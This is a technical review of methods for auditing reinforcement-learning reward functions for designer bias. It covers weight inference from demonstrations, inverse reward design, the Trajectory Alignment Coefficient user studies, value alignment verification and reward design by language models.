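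None of these experiments tested reward designers, although comparisons of doctors' stated weights with statistical ones raise similar doubts about professionals. Published rewards certainly leave room for the error. One in the driving review measures speed error as a fraction of 40 km/h, and distance from the ideal path as a fraction of 2 metres, half the width of a lane. The distance term has a weight of 0.5, so being 1 metre off the path is penalised as much as being 10 km/h off the right speed. If an engineer adapted the reward to lanes twice as wide by changing the 2 metres to 4 but left the weight alone, being 1 metre off would be penalised only as much as being 5 km/h off, even though nobody had decided to halve the penalty for distance relative to speed.

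The list of attributes can also distort their weights. Decision analysts describe a splitting effect, in which people give an objective more total weight when a questionnaire divides it into parts. Knox and colleagues warn of a related problem in reward functions whose terms measure overlapping outcomes. For example, a penalty for collisions covers injuries and damage to the car, while a penalty for repair costs covers that damage and ordinary wear. A designer who weights each penalty without accounting for the other counts the damage to the car twice.

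## Simulation tests of methods that infer the intended trade-off

To find errors like these, an auditor needs a method that recovers the trade-offs people intend. Researchers usually test such methods in simulation, where they choose the weights, hide them from the method and check whether it recovers them. Some methods infer the weights from demonstrations, while others use the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

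### From weights to behaviour and back

Lu and colleagues call their method dynamic weight-based preference inference. In a simulator, it is easy to choose a set of weights, train an agent on them and record its behaviour. Repeating this for many sets of weights produces pairs of weights and behaviour, and a neural network can learn from these pairs to infer the weights from the behaviour.

The method first trains one agent that can act on any weights. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. In the simplest test environment, the program keeps a separate table of estimates for every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With five or six objectives, this would require far too many tables, so a single neural network takes the weights as an extra input, and the program draws new weights at the start of every training run. Yang,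 Sun and Narasimhan had already trained one network to cover all linear weightings in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019). Their algorithm also uses what the agent learns under one set of weights to improve its behaviour under others.

The trained agent then produces demonstrations for each set of weights. In half of the demonstrations, it always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the other half, the program rules out the worst actions in each situation and picks randomly among the rest, with probabilities that depend on the estimates. These poorer demonstrations often include the second- or third-best action but rarely a terrible one.

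Finally, a second network learns to predict the weights from the total amount of each objective that the agent achieved. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert w_i - f(\phi(\tau_i)) \rVert^2$$

Here w_i is the set of weights behind demonstration τ_i, φ(τ_i) is the list of totals, and f is the network. After training, the network can infer weights from a new demonstration in less than a second, without anyone having to answer questions.

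If many different weights lead to the same behaviour, the network cannot tell them apart, and it minimises squared error by predicting their average. In an audit, a rider who chose policy B in the driving example would get a weight of about 0.46, the middle of the range from 2/7 to 5/8, however strongly that rider felt about safety. The average also depends on which weights the researchers put in the training set.

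### Three test environments

Lu and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent chooses among ten treasures and loses a point for every step, so it must trade treasure value against travel time. In Traffic, the agent fetches two items and can save time by walking on a road with moving cars. The five objectives are time, items, staying off the road, avoiding collisions and avoiding walls. In Item Gathering, the agent collects coloured items alongside another agent that seeks only red ones. One of the six objectives is the other agent's success, which a competitive demonstrator weights negatively.

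They compared the method with two older ones. The projection method, which Akiko Ikenaga and Sachiyo Arai published in 2018, guesses some weights, trains an agent on them and checks whether the agent's totals match the demonstrator's. If they don't, it tries other weights. A 2022 method by Naoya Takayama and Arai, multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning, uses the mismatch to decide how to change each weight:

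$$w_n \leftarrow w_n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\log k}{N}}\right)^{-(\mu_n-\mu_n^E)}$$

There are k objectives and N rounds. The agent's average total for objective n is μ_n, and the demonstrator's is μ_n^E. If the agent achieves more of an objective than the demonstrator did, the weight on that objective falls. Both older methods have to train an agent for every new guess at the weights, and start again for every new demonstrator.

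The table shows how much better the new method did. The new method's times include training both of its networks. For Traffic and Item Gathering, the error is the squared difference between the totals an agent achieves with the inferred weights and with the true ones.

| Environment | Against projection | Against multiplicative weights | Time saved against projection | Time saved against multiplicative weights |
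|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | accuracy 20% higher | accuracy 42% higher | 94.8% | 88.4% |
| Traffic | error 94.9% lower | error 98.1% lower | 88.4% | 68.0% |
| Item Gathering | error 75.2% lower | error 75.0% lower | 81.7% | 49.9% |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the new method was right every time, even though half of the demonstrations were poor. But this test is easier than it seems, because every treasure weight from 0.51 to 1 leads to the same treasure. A method that ignored the demonstration and always answered 0.75 would be right for about half of the weights.

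### The recovered weights

The first version of the paper, which Lu and colleagues released in 2023, lists the weights that each method recovered. In Deep Sea Treasure, the new method's answers mostly lie near the middle of the correct range: 0.75 for the range from 0.51 to 1, for example, and 0.42 for the range from 0.34 to 0.50. It got all ten treasures right. The projection method got eight right from good demonstrations and nine from poor ones. Multiplicative weights got nine right from good demonstrations and seven from poor ones. (Lu and colleagues print 80% for the last case, but three of the ten listed weights are outside the correct range.)

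In Traffic, one of the demonstrators takes the longest and safest route. These are its true weights and what each method inferred from good demonstrations:

| | Time | Items | Staying off the road | Avoiding collisions | Avoiding walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Dynamic weight-based inference | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
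| Multiplicative weights | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An auditor using the projection method would conclude that this very cautious demonstrator didn't care about collisions at all. This may be because an agent that never steps on the road never meets a car, so a weight on staying off the road can explain its behaviour without any weight on collisions. The new method got the collision weight right but estimated the weight on staying off the road at half its true value.

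Multiplicative weights put at least 99% of the weight on time for all four types of demonstrator in Traffic. The totals for time are much larger than those for collisions and may have dominated the update. Whatever the cause, a method that gives the same answer for careful and reckless walkers is easy to beat, so the 98% reduction in error is little evidence of how good the new method is.

The new method also made a large mistake in Item Gathering. The cooperative demonstrator gave red items twice the weight of green or yellow ones (0.30 against 0.15), but from good demonstrations the network inferred 0.07 for red and 0.28 for each of the others. It inferred almost the same weights for the generous demonstrator, which leaves red items to the other agent. A likely explanation is that the cooperative demonstrator also put a weight of 0.30 on the other agent's success, so it gained nothing by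 taking a red item that the other agent would have taken anyway. It may therefore have behaved much like the generous demonstrator, despite having different values.

The 2024 version reports accurate weights for Item Gathering, including the negative weight of the competitive demonstrator. It also compares recording a demonstration as totals for each objective with recording it as counts of how often the agent visited each square. Totals worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, visit counts worked better in Traffic, and the two did about equally well in Item Gathering. Lu and colleagues suggest that in an unpredictable environment the route may reveal more than the outcome. For example, a driver who takes a risk without crashing has the same collision total as a careful driver.

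### Easier conditions than an audit

The same agent that produced the training data also played the demonstrators in these tests, and it made the same kind of mistakes. In the 2023 version, for example, poor demonstrations had one or two unnecessary steps, and the network had trained on demonstrations with extra steps. People may make mistakes that are absent from the training data. In the 2024 tests, the network also received the average of 100 demonstrations for each set of weights, far more than most people would be willing to give.

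*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) illustrates how much harder the task is with less data. It inferred a robot's reward weights from a single human demonstration in a simulated home. The inferred weights had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with weights designed by human experts, where 1 would mean identical proportions. With two objectives, 0.707 is the similarity between weighting them equally and ignoring one of them. The paper suggests that the demonstrations were ambiguous because several similar weightings can produce the same trajectory. It treats the experts' weights as correct, so it attributes the gap to errors in the inference. An auditor might instead attribute the same gap to errors in the experts' weights, and the similarity score can't show which explanation is right.

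Lu and colleagues also assume that people's preferences are linear (expressible as a weighted sum), which rules out some reasonable preferences. In the driving example, a car that scored 8.5 for speed and 4 for safety would be safer than A and faster than B, but no weight would make it the best option. Someone who wants the fastest car with a safety score of at least 4 would choose it, and any weight fitted to that choice would misrepresent what they want.

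The method also requires a complete list of objectives and a correct way to measure each one. Lu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Advances in multi-objective reinforcement learning with applications to energy management*, extends the tests to realistic energy-management simulations. These tasks are more practical, but the method still relies on the same assumptions.

### Recent methods with weaker assumptions

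Some newer methods learn the objectives as well as the trade-off. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a teacher's comparisons to build a reward with several components. In simulations of energy management and highway driving, agents trained on this reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one. If an audit used such a method, a badly measured objective in the written reward would not necessarily carry over into the inferred preferences.

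The method of Adikari and colleagues learns a separate reward from each teacher. For instance, two teachers might both judge a running robot by its speed, jump height and energy use but disagree about how much each matters. In simulated tasks that included locomotion and closing a drawer, keeping the teachers separate gave results closer to those from training on the true rewards than the alternatives did. The method trains a set of policies and lets the people affected choose among them, so the teachers' disagreements stay visible rather than being averaged out.

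Adikari and colleagues' way of asking questions suits simulated teachers better than human ones. If a teacher always answers with the same weights, the answers reveal only one combination of the objectives, so the researchers ask for each comparison under slightly different weights, drawn at random around the teacher's own. A program can easily answer as if it cared 5% more about energy, but a person probably can't.

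Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, calculate how many comparisons it takes to recover linear weights when people answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here d is the number of objectives, ε is the error the auditor will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and no method can avoid this growth. The result also requires the pairs to differ in enough ways. If every drive that is more comfortable is also safer by a proportional amount, no number of comparisons can separate the weight on comfort from the weight on safety.

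In the model of Drago and colleagues, an answer of "incomparable" becomes more likely as the objectives conflict more strongly. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats such answers sensibly has a convex loss, so a search for the best fit can get stuck at a worse one. Their bound on the error therefore includes a term that more data doesn't remove. Allowing "incomparable" answers makes the model more realistic, but an auditor can no longer be sure that the fitted preferences are the best available explanation of the data.

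### Reading a written reward as evidence

These methods all need demonstrations or comparisons, whereas inverse reward design starts with the reward the designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain it with the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight into lava when it is used in a place that has some.

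The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the written weights and w* the true ones, meaning those that express what the designer wants. Let φ̃(w̃) be the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that a robot trained on w̃ accumulates in the designer's training environment. The true value of that behaviour is w*·φ̃(w̃), and the probability of writing w̃ is:

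$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w^*) = \sum_{w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi(w')\big)$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula again, except that the designer chooses among rewards instead of trajectories. The sum runs over every reward the designer could have written (an integral, if the weights can take any value), and β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

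$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w^*)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}$$

P(w*) is the prior, the analyst's belief about the true weights before seeing the written ones. Dividing by Z(w*) stops a candidate from looking plausible merely because it assigns high values to everything.

Alice's training environment has no lava, so every robot spends zero steps on it, whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. A true weight of −10 explains her written reward as well as a weight of 0 or 10, so the analyst's beliefs about lava do not change. Her weight on grass does provide evidence, because she saw how the robot behaved around it. The method thus distinguishes a zero weight that the designer tested from one that only means she never considered the feature.

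Calculating Z exactly would require training a robot for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. In the other, they train a robot on the written reward in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations.

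### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to act on these uncertain beliefs. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 9 steps. The analyst considers three equally likely weights for lava:

| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| 10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
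| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

The written reward gives lava a weight of 0 and favours the direct route. The average reward also favours that route, because planning for the average ignores the uncertainty. The robot goes round the lava only when it plans for the worst case.

Planning for the worst case requires a sensible zero point, because rewards are relative. If one action happened to score zero under every set of weights, the planner would choose it over any alternative that even one set rated below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best. The robot then treats what the designer saw and approved as the normal case. They also got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step. Taking it once for a whole route works only if one set of sampled weights is suitably pessimistic about every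 kind of terrain.

### The lava experiments

The training maps in the experiments were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava if the reward relied on the first sensor. Inverse reward design treats the two sensors as equally likely to be the one the designer meant, so a cautious robot using it went to a target on which both agreed.

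The more realistic versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and the written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the reward was a direct function of the 50 numbers, the cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than the literal one. When a classifier first labelled each square as target, dirt or grass, both did worse. If there was enough lava, the classifier was likely to label some of it as the target, and the inference relied on those labels.

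These results show that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, but the robot would be just as wary of anything else new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to using the method well.

### Asking the designer to choose between bad options

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how to ask such questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins with a reward that penalises only price, sees the program buy a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The program now buys the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one the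 next time she shops.

Her written reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best of the first set. To learn more, the method has her choose between two rewards that would both lead to worse choices. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight, which is as bad for her as paying $9, and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

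The tests used 100 flights with 20 features each and a grid world with 20 objects. Having the designer choose from small sets of rewards produced better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and the method often recovered the true reward completely. But a program played the designer, choosing its answers with the same formula the method used to interpret them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to choose between two rewards that differ in many ways. They also tested questions in which the designer sets only a few weights while the rest stay fixed.

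### Searching for situations in which a reward fails

Alice can answer a question about overnight flights only if the method includes some in the options. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, search for situations that would force a designer to think again. The designer writes a reward for a few traffic scenes, and inverse reward design produces a range of true rewards that fit it. The program then goes through a random sample of other scenes and scores each one by how much the designer's response would narrow that range:

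$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answers so far, answer for } M)\big]$$

M is a scene, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the beliefs about the weights are. The program shows the designer the scene with the highest score, the designer revises the reward, and the search starts again. The highest-scoring scenes are those in which plausible rewards lead to different driving, while a scene scores low if they all lead to the same driving. In some of the high-scoring scenes, the current reward is likely to be wrong.

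He and Dragan tested the search on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. The reward weighs six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the search led to better driving in new scenes than picking scenes at random or picking those with the most traffic and obstacles close to the car. Crowded scenes often exposed no new flaws, because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In one scene the search found, the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

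He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs. No true reward was available, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as no collisions and no leaving the road. Rewards designed with the help of the search led to the fewest violations in new scenes. Counting violations alone would have missed several of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures, because the car broke none of the seven rules in them. In some of these scenes, it only just missed another car.

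This study is stronger evidence than the simulations with planted weights, because real people wrote the rewards and then saw what they had missed. But it is small and covers only one driving task, and the search needs a simulator that can generate the situations the car will meet. If real roads contain a situation the simulator can't generate, both the designer and the search will miss it.

### Wrong weights and forgotten situations

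Demonstrations can reveal that a designer has given an objective the wrong weight, as long as the list of objectives includes it and the demonstrators faced a choice that depended on it. They are a poor way to find situations the designer forgot, because they don't show how people feel about things they never encountered, such as driving near lava.

Inverse reward design, by contrast, needs no user data to flag a situation the designer forgot, but it recovers the designer's preferences, which may differ from those of riders. He and Dragan's search could help if an auditor showed the scenes it finds to riders as well as engineers, because riders could say whether they would accept a near miss even if they couldn't write a reward.

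Recovering planted weights shows that a method's calculations work when its assumptions hold, and failing such a test is a good reason not to use the method in an audit. But designer bias is a difference between two sets of preferences, and each of these studies simulates only one, the users' in Lu and colleagues and the designer's in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A more direct test would give simulated users one set of weights, plant a known error in a written reward, and count the errors the audit catches and the false alarms it raises.

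Simulated designers also err less systematically than real ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers' mistakes are random and independent, and leave systematic errors to future work. However, most of the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment made the same mistake, and inverse reward design would infer from some of their rewards that they wanted the agent to drink forever.

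## User studies that check a designed reward against people's judgments

Real designers share habits that simulated ones lack, so a check on their rewards has to be tested on real people. In two small studies, researchers showed practitioners a ranking of finished trajectories and asked them to choose or tune a reward. The studies tested whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how well a reward agrees with that ranking, led to better rewards. The coefficient was developed from the preference-ordering check on published driving rewards.

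### The coefficient with ties

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* bases the coefficient on Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings that allows for ties:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs on which the person has a preference but the reward gives equal returns. Y₀ is the number on which the person is indifferent but the returns differ. Pairs tied on both sides are in none of these counts. The coefficient still runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It is 0 when agreements and disagreements are equal in number, and random rewards would average about 0.

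Take the driving reward that gives 10 points per km on a 10 km trip and subtracts 60 for a collision, and suppose a rider judges five pairs:

| The rider prefers | Return | To | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth completed trip | 100 | Staying parked | 0 | Agreement |
| Smooth completed trip | 100 | Crash after 8 km | 20 | Agreement |
| Staying parked | 0 | Crash after 5 km | −10 | Agreement |
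| Staying parked | 0 | Crash after 8 km | 20 | Disagreement |
| Smooth completed trip | 100 | Completed trip with hard braking | 100 | Tie in the reward |

Here P = 3, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, so the coefficient is 2/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45. If the reward had ordered the last pair correctly, the result would be 0.6, and if it had reversed the pair, 0.2. One failure occurs because the collision penalty is too small, and the other because the reward leaves out comfort. An auditor would have to look at the pairs themselves to find these causes.

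The coefficient also treats every pair as equally important. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* applies it to Knox's example of a reward that correctly ranks a completed trip, staying parked and a crash, but ranks driving a car that crashes on 10% of its trips above leaving it parked. Most people would rather leave that car parked. The reward disagrees with them on one of six pairs, so the coefficient is still fairly high, at 0.67, even though that is the only pair that determines whether an unsafe car is driven.

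Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if both trajectories in a pair start from the same situation. The shaping terms cancel and leave only −Φ(start), which is the same for both. The proof covers infinite trajectories. If a recording stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(last situation) remains, so an auditor who uses short clips could score a reward lower because of harmless shaping.

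People can rank only a limited number of trajectories, but in Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with coefficients based on 1,200. To make the 12 varied, the researchers took them from agents partly trained on different rewards. A car on public roads can behave in many more ways than an agent in Hungry-Thirsty's 4 × 4 grid, so a driving study would probably need more than 12.

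### Choosing between two rewards

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Each reward was either written by someone in the experiment by Booth and colleagues or a rescaled version of one. All the practitioners could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, that supposedly came from an expert. They worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the coefficient for each reward, and with the coefficient plus a chart comparing the two rankings.

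With the reward functions alone, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. They picked correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient and 95% with the chart. The workload they reported on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

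The researchers generated the preference summary themselves, without an expert, from the number of steps the agent spent free of hunger. They then used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of a summary of correct preferences, but it can't show whether a person's preferences would have been correct.

Most participants (73%) liked the version with the chart best. One said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". An auditor looking for the cause of a mismatch would need the same detail.

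### Tuning eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested a harder task with human judgments. In Lunar Lander, a small simulation, an agent must land a craft between two flags. Its reward has eight weights, covering progress towards the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, each of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. One of the study's authors acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of trajectories from video clips, without seeing any numbers. Eleven practitioners then tuned the weights to match these judgments. All saw the returns for both trajectories in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change to the weights.

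Agents trained on six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards. Workload was 2.81 with the coefficient and 4.07 without it. The work was still slow, with participants revising their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

| Coefficient of the final reward | Landings on the pad | Saw the coefficient |
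|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

The 20% comes from a single participant. With so few people, the difference between the groups is barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), and one more success in the smaller group could have made it non-significant.

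In the table, low coefficients went with failure and the highest with success, but those in between predicted the outcome poorly. One reward scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and always did. The two had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely, but the failed reward penalised tilt ten times as heavily and deducted 0.1 points for every step with an engine on. Running the main engine for 200 steps lost the agent 20 points, as much as the difference between a safe landing (10) and a crash (−10). That may be why the agent never learned to fly to the pad.

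The reward is checked on a fixed set of cases, the expert's clips, called the audit distribution. During training, an agent tries many behaviours outside that set, so a reward can rank most of the clips correctly and still favour behaviour that none of them contains. The result of training also depends on how easily an agent can learn from the reward. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It may have failed because the agent rarely earned those points, or because a safe landing away from the pad earned just as many.

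### Two fits to the same preferences

The researchers next let a program choose the weights. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreements and disagreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, which an algorithm can maximise. With the expert's 148 judgments, it produced rewards that led to 70% of landings being on the pad. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model the standard way, with cross-entropy loss, led to 50%, a difference that could be chance. Lunar Lander's own hand-written reward achieved 100%. An auditor who treated the learned weights as the standard would have changed a reward that already did what the expert wanted.

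One study in Gran Turismo 7, a racing game, fitted one or two weights of an existing reward and held the others fixed, so the inferred weights can be compared directly with the designers' own. The preferences for fast driving came from lap times, and the other preferences came from experts, who ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid.

| Preferred style | Weight | Hand-written | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
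|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

For aggressive and timid driving, the two fits give the same direction for how the hand-written weights depart from the preferences, but different amounts. For fast driving, even the direction differs. The designers' weight on progress was twice the right amount according to the cross-entropy fit, but a seventh of it according to the Soft-TAC fit. The fixed weights made some preferences impossible to match. Cross-entropy keeps adjusting the weight to reduce such errors, while Soft-TAC largely ignores them once they are big enough. Training showed that the Soft-TAC fit had the direction right. Cars trained with a weight of 7.0 lapped about five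 seconds faster than those trained with the designers' 1.0, and cars trained with 0.5 were slower than both. Without this test, an auditor could have concluded that the designers gave progress too much weight when they had given it too little.

### How few questions can test a reward

A coefficient measures the degree of agreement, but some audits only need a pass or a fail. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest set of questions that shows whether a robot shares a person's values. A robot passes if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the person's reward.

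The test is simple when both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Let w′ be the robot's weights, and let φ list how much of each feature a policy achieves. The robot's reward has to satisfy

$$w'\cdot\big(\phi(\text{best}) - \phi(\text{other})\big) > 0$$

for the person's best option and every inferior one. Each inequality rules out half of all possible weights, and the robot passes if its weights are in the region that remains. In the driving example, where riders prefer B, the comparisons with A and C give the familiar limits: the weight on speed has to be below 5/8 and above 2/7. A further policy E = (3, 8) would require a weight above 1/5, but any weight above 2/7 already satisfies that, so the test can leave E out. Brown and colleagues remove such redundant questions by linear programming. Their full version compares actions in every situation, assuming that the person's best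 policy follows.

The inequality has to be strict. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it would pass a test that allowed ties even though it does not constrain the robot's behaviour.

In a small grid world with a goal and some water, two questions were enough to check the robot's reward. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering over dry squares, and the other that it preferred crossing dry squares to crossing water. The result holds only for that environment. For example, if wider roads made policy D = (9, 5) possible, the driving test would have to compare B with D instead of with A, because B beats D only when the weight on speed is below 1/2, which is stricter than the limit of 5/8 for beating A.

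An auditor can read the weights of a hand-written reward and check the inequalities without querying the system, but people's answers are scarce. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences from a simulated person and condensed them into a six-question test that classified every reward correctly. The person still has to answer all 100 questions, but the designer can then run the short test on each revision of the reward with almost no effort.

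The method did much worse with real judgments. In a pilot study that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards meant to be about half aligned and half misaligned. Some of the errors may come from how the researchers labelled the rewards. They called a reward aligned if one trajectory it produced looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that such a reward could still fail elsewhere. The test can also be too strict when its questions compare two bad trajectories, because it then rejects rewards that rank bad options wrongly even if their best policy is correct.

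### A separate reward for each environment

Designers can also make fewer errors when they design a reward for each environment separately. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, 30 people set reward weights for five grid worlds, and another 60 did so for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person, a vase and a table. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments together. It also led to 69.8% less regret, meaning the true reward lost in new settings compared with the best possible behaviour.

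To combine the separate rewards, the method treats each as evidence about a common set of true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, M_i)$$

Here w̃ᵢ are the weights a person wrote for environment Mᵢ. Suppose a designer gives speed a weight of 0.4 on a motorway and 0.7 on a country road. If any weight from 0.3 to 0.6 leads to the same driving on the motorway, and any weight from 0.5 to 0.9 leads to the same driving on the country road, then a weight between 0.5 and 0.6 suits both. An auditor who compared the raw numbers would see an inconsistency that has no effect on behaviour.

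The advantage of separate design depended on how many kinds of terrain each world contained and how many worlds there were. With five kinds of terrain in total, separate design helped most when each world contained three or four. It made little difference when each contained two, because the trade-offs were easy anyway, or all five, because each world was as hard as the whole problem. It saved a significant amount of time with five worlds but not with three, seven or nine.

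The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked for weights that would reproduce it, so participants did not decide what the robot should do. Separate design therefore reduces errors in turning a known aim into numbers, but it does not establish whether other people share that aim.

### Rewards written by language models

When a language model writes the reward, the engineer no longer sets the numbers, but people still describe the task, and a person or model still has to judge the result. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used this approach to train racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined over time. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rewards, including the weights. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the trained agents in pairs using video and driving data, and one of the researchers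 commented on each round's winner. From the second round on, the system calculated each new reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient against the accumulated preferences and trained agents only on the best-scoring rewards.

In this system, a coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1's judgments give too little weight to sportsmanship, the filter will favour rewards with the same bias. The engineers' assumptions also remain in the prompt, which included variable names and comments that the researchers had taken care to make clear.

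*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the October 2026 benchmark, gives some evidence of how well a model judges behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the candidate rewards and, in the methods that worked without benchmark scores, also judged the resulting behaviour. The study's two human raters scored 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of task completion differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, for both good and bad policies. Claude's ratings differed by about 0.42 on the best policies. Claude also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, a problem noticed only when people watched them.

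Hand-written rewards are also an unreliable standard. The benchmark's reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these requires the robot to face forwards or take steps, so a scripted robot could score well by hopping backwards. Claude did not see the benchmark's rewards, but on simple manipulation tasks, Claude's rewards were much closer to the benchmark's than random rewards were, as measured by a distance between reward functions. Much of the similarity must come from describing the same task, but the benchmarks are public, so Claude may also have learned human designers' habits from the benchmarks' code.

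Human raters differ in their judgments. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion, based on the 24 clips both of them saw, and at 0.54 for naturalness, based on 17. Even on completion, they gave exactly the same rating only 42% of the time. A reward may therefore differ from one person's idea of natural movement no more than two people differ from each other. On this evidence, using a language model moves designer bias into the task description, the model's training and the choice of judge.

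### Asking people and watching them

These studies relied on judgments that someone gave on request or researchers calculated from a measure of success. None inferred preferences from people's ordinary behaviour, and the two kinds of evidence can conflict. In a driving simulator, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) found that people preferred to ride in a car that drove more defensively than they did. More than 80% preferred the style they thought was their own, but many were wrong about which style that was. In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some drivers preferred a style like their own. Most favoured a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

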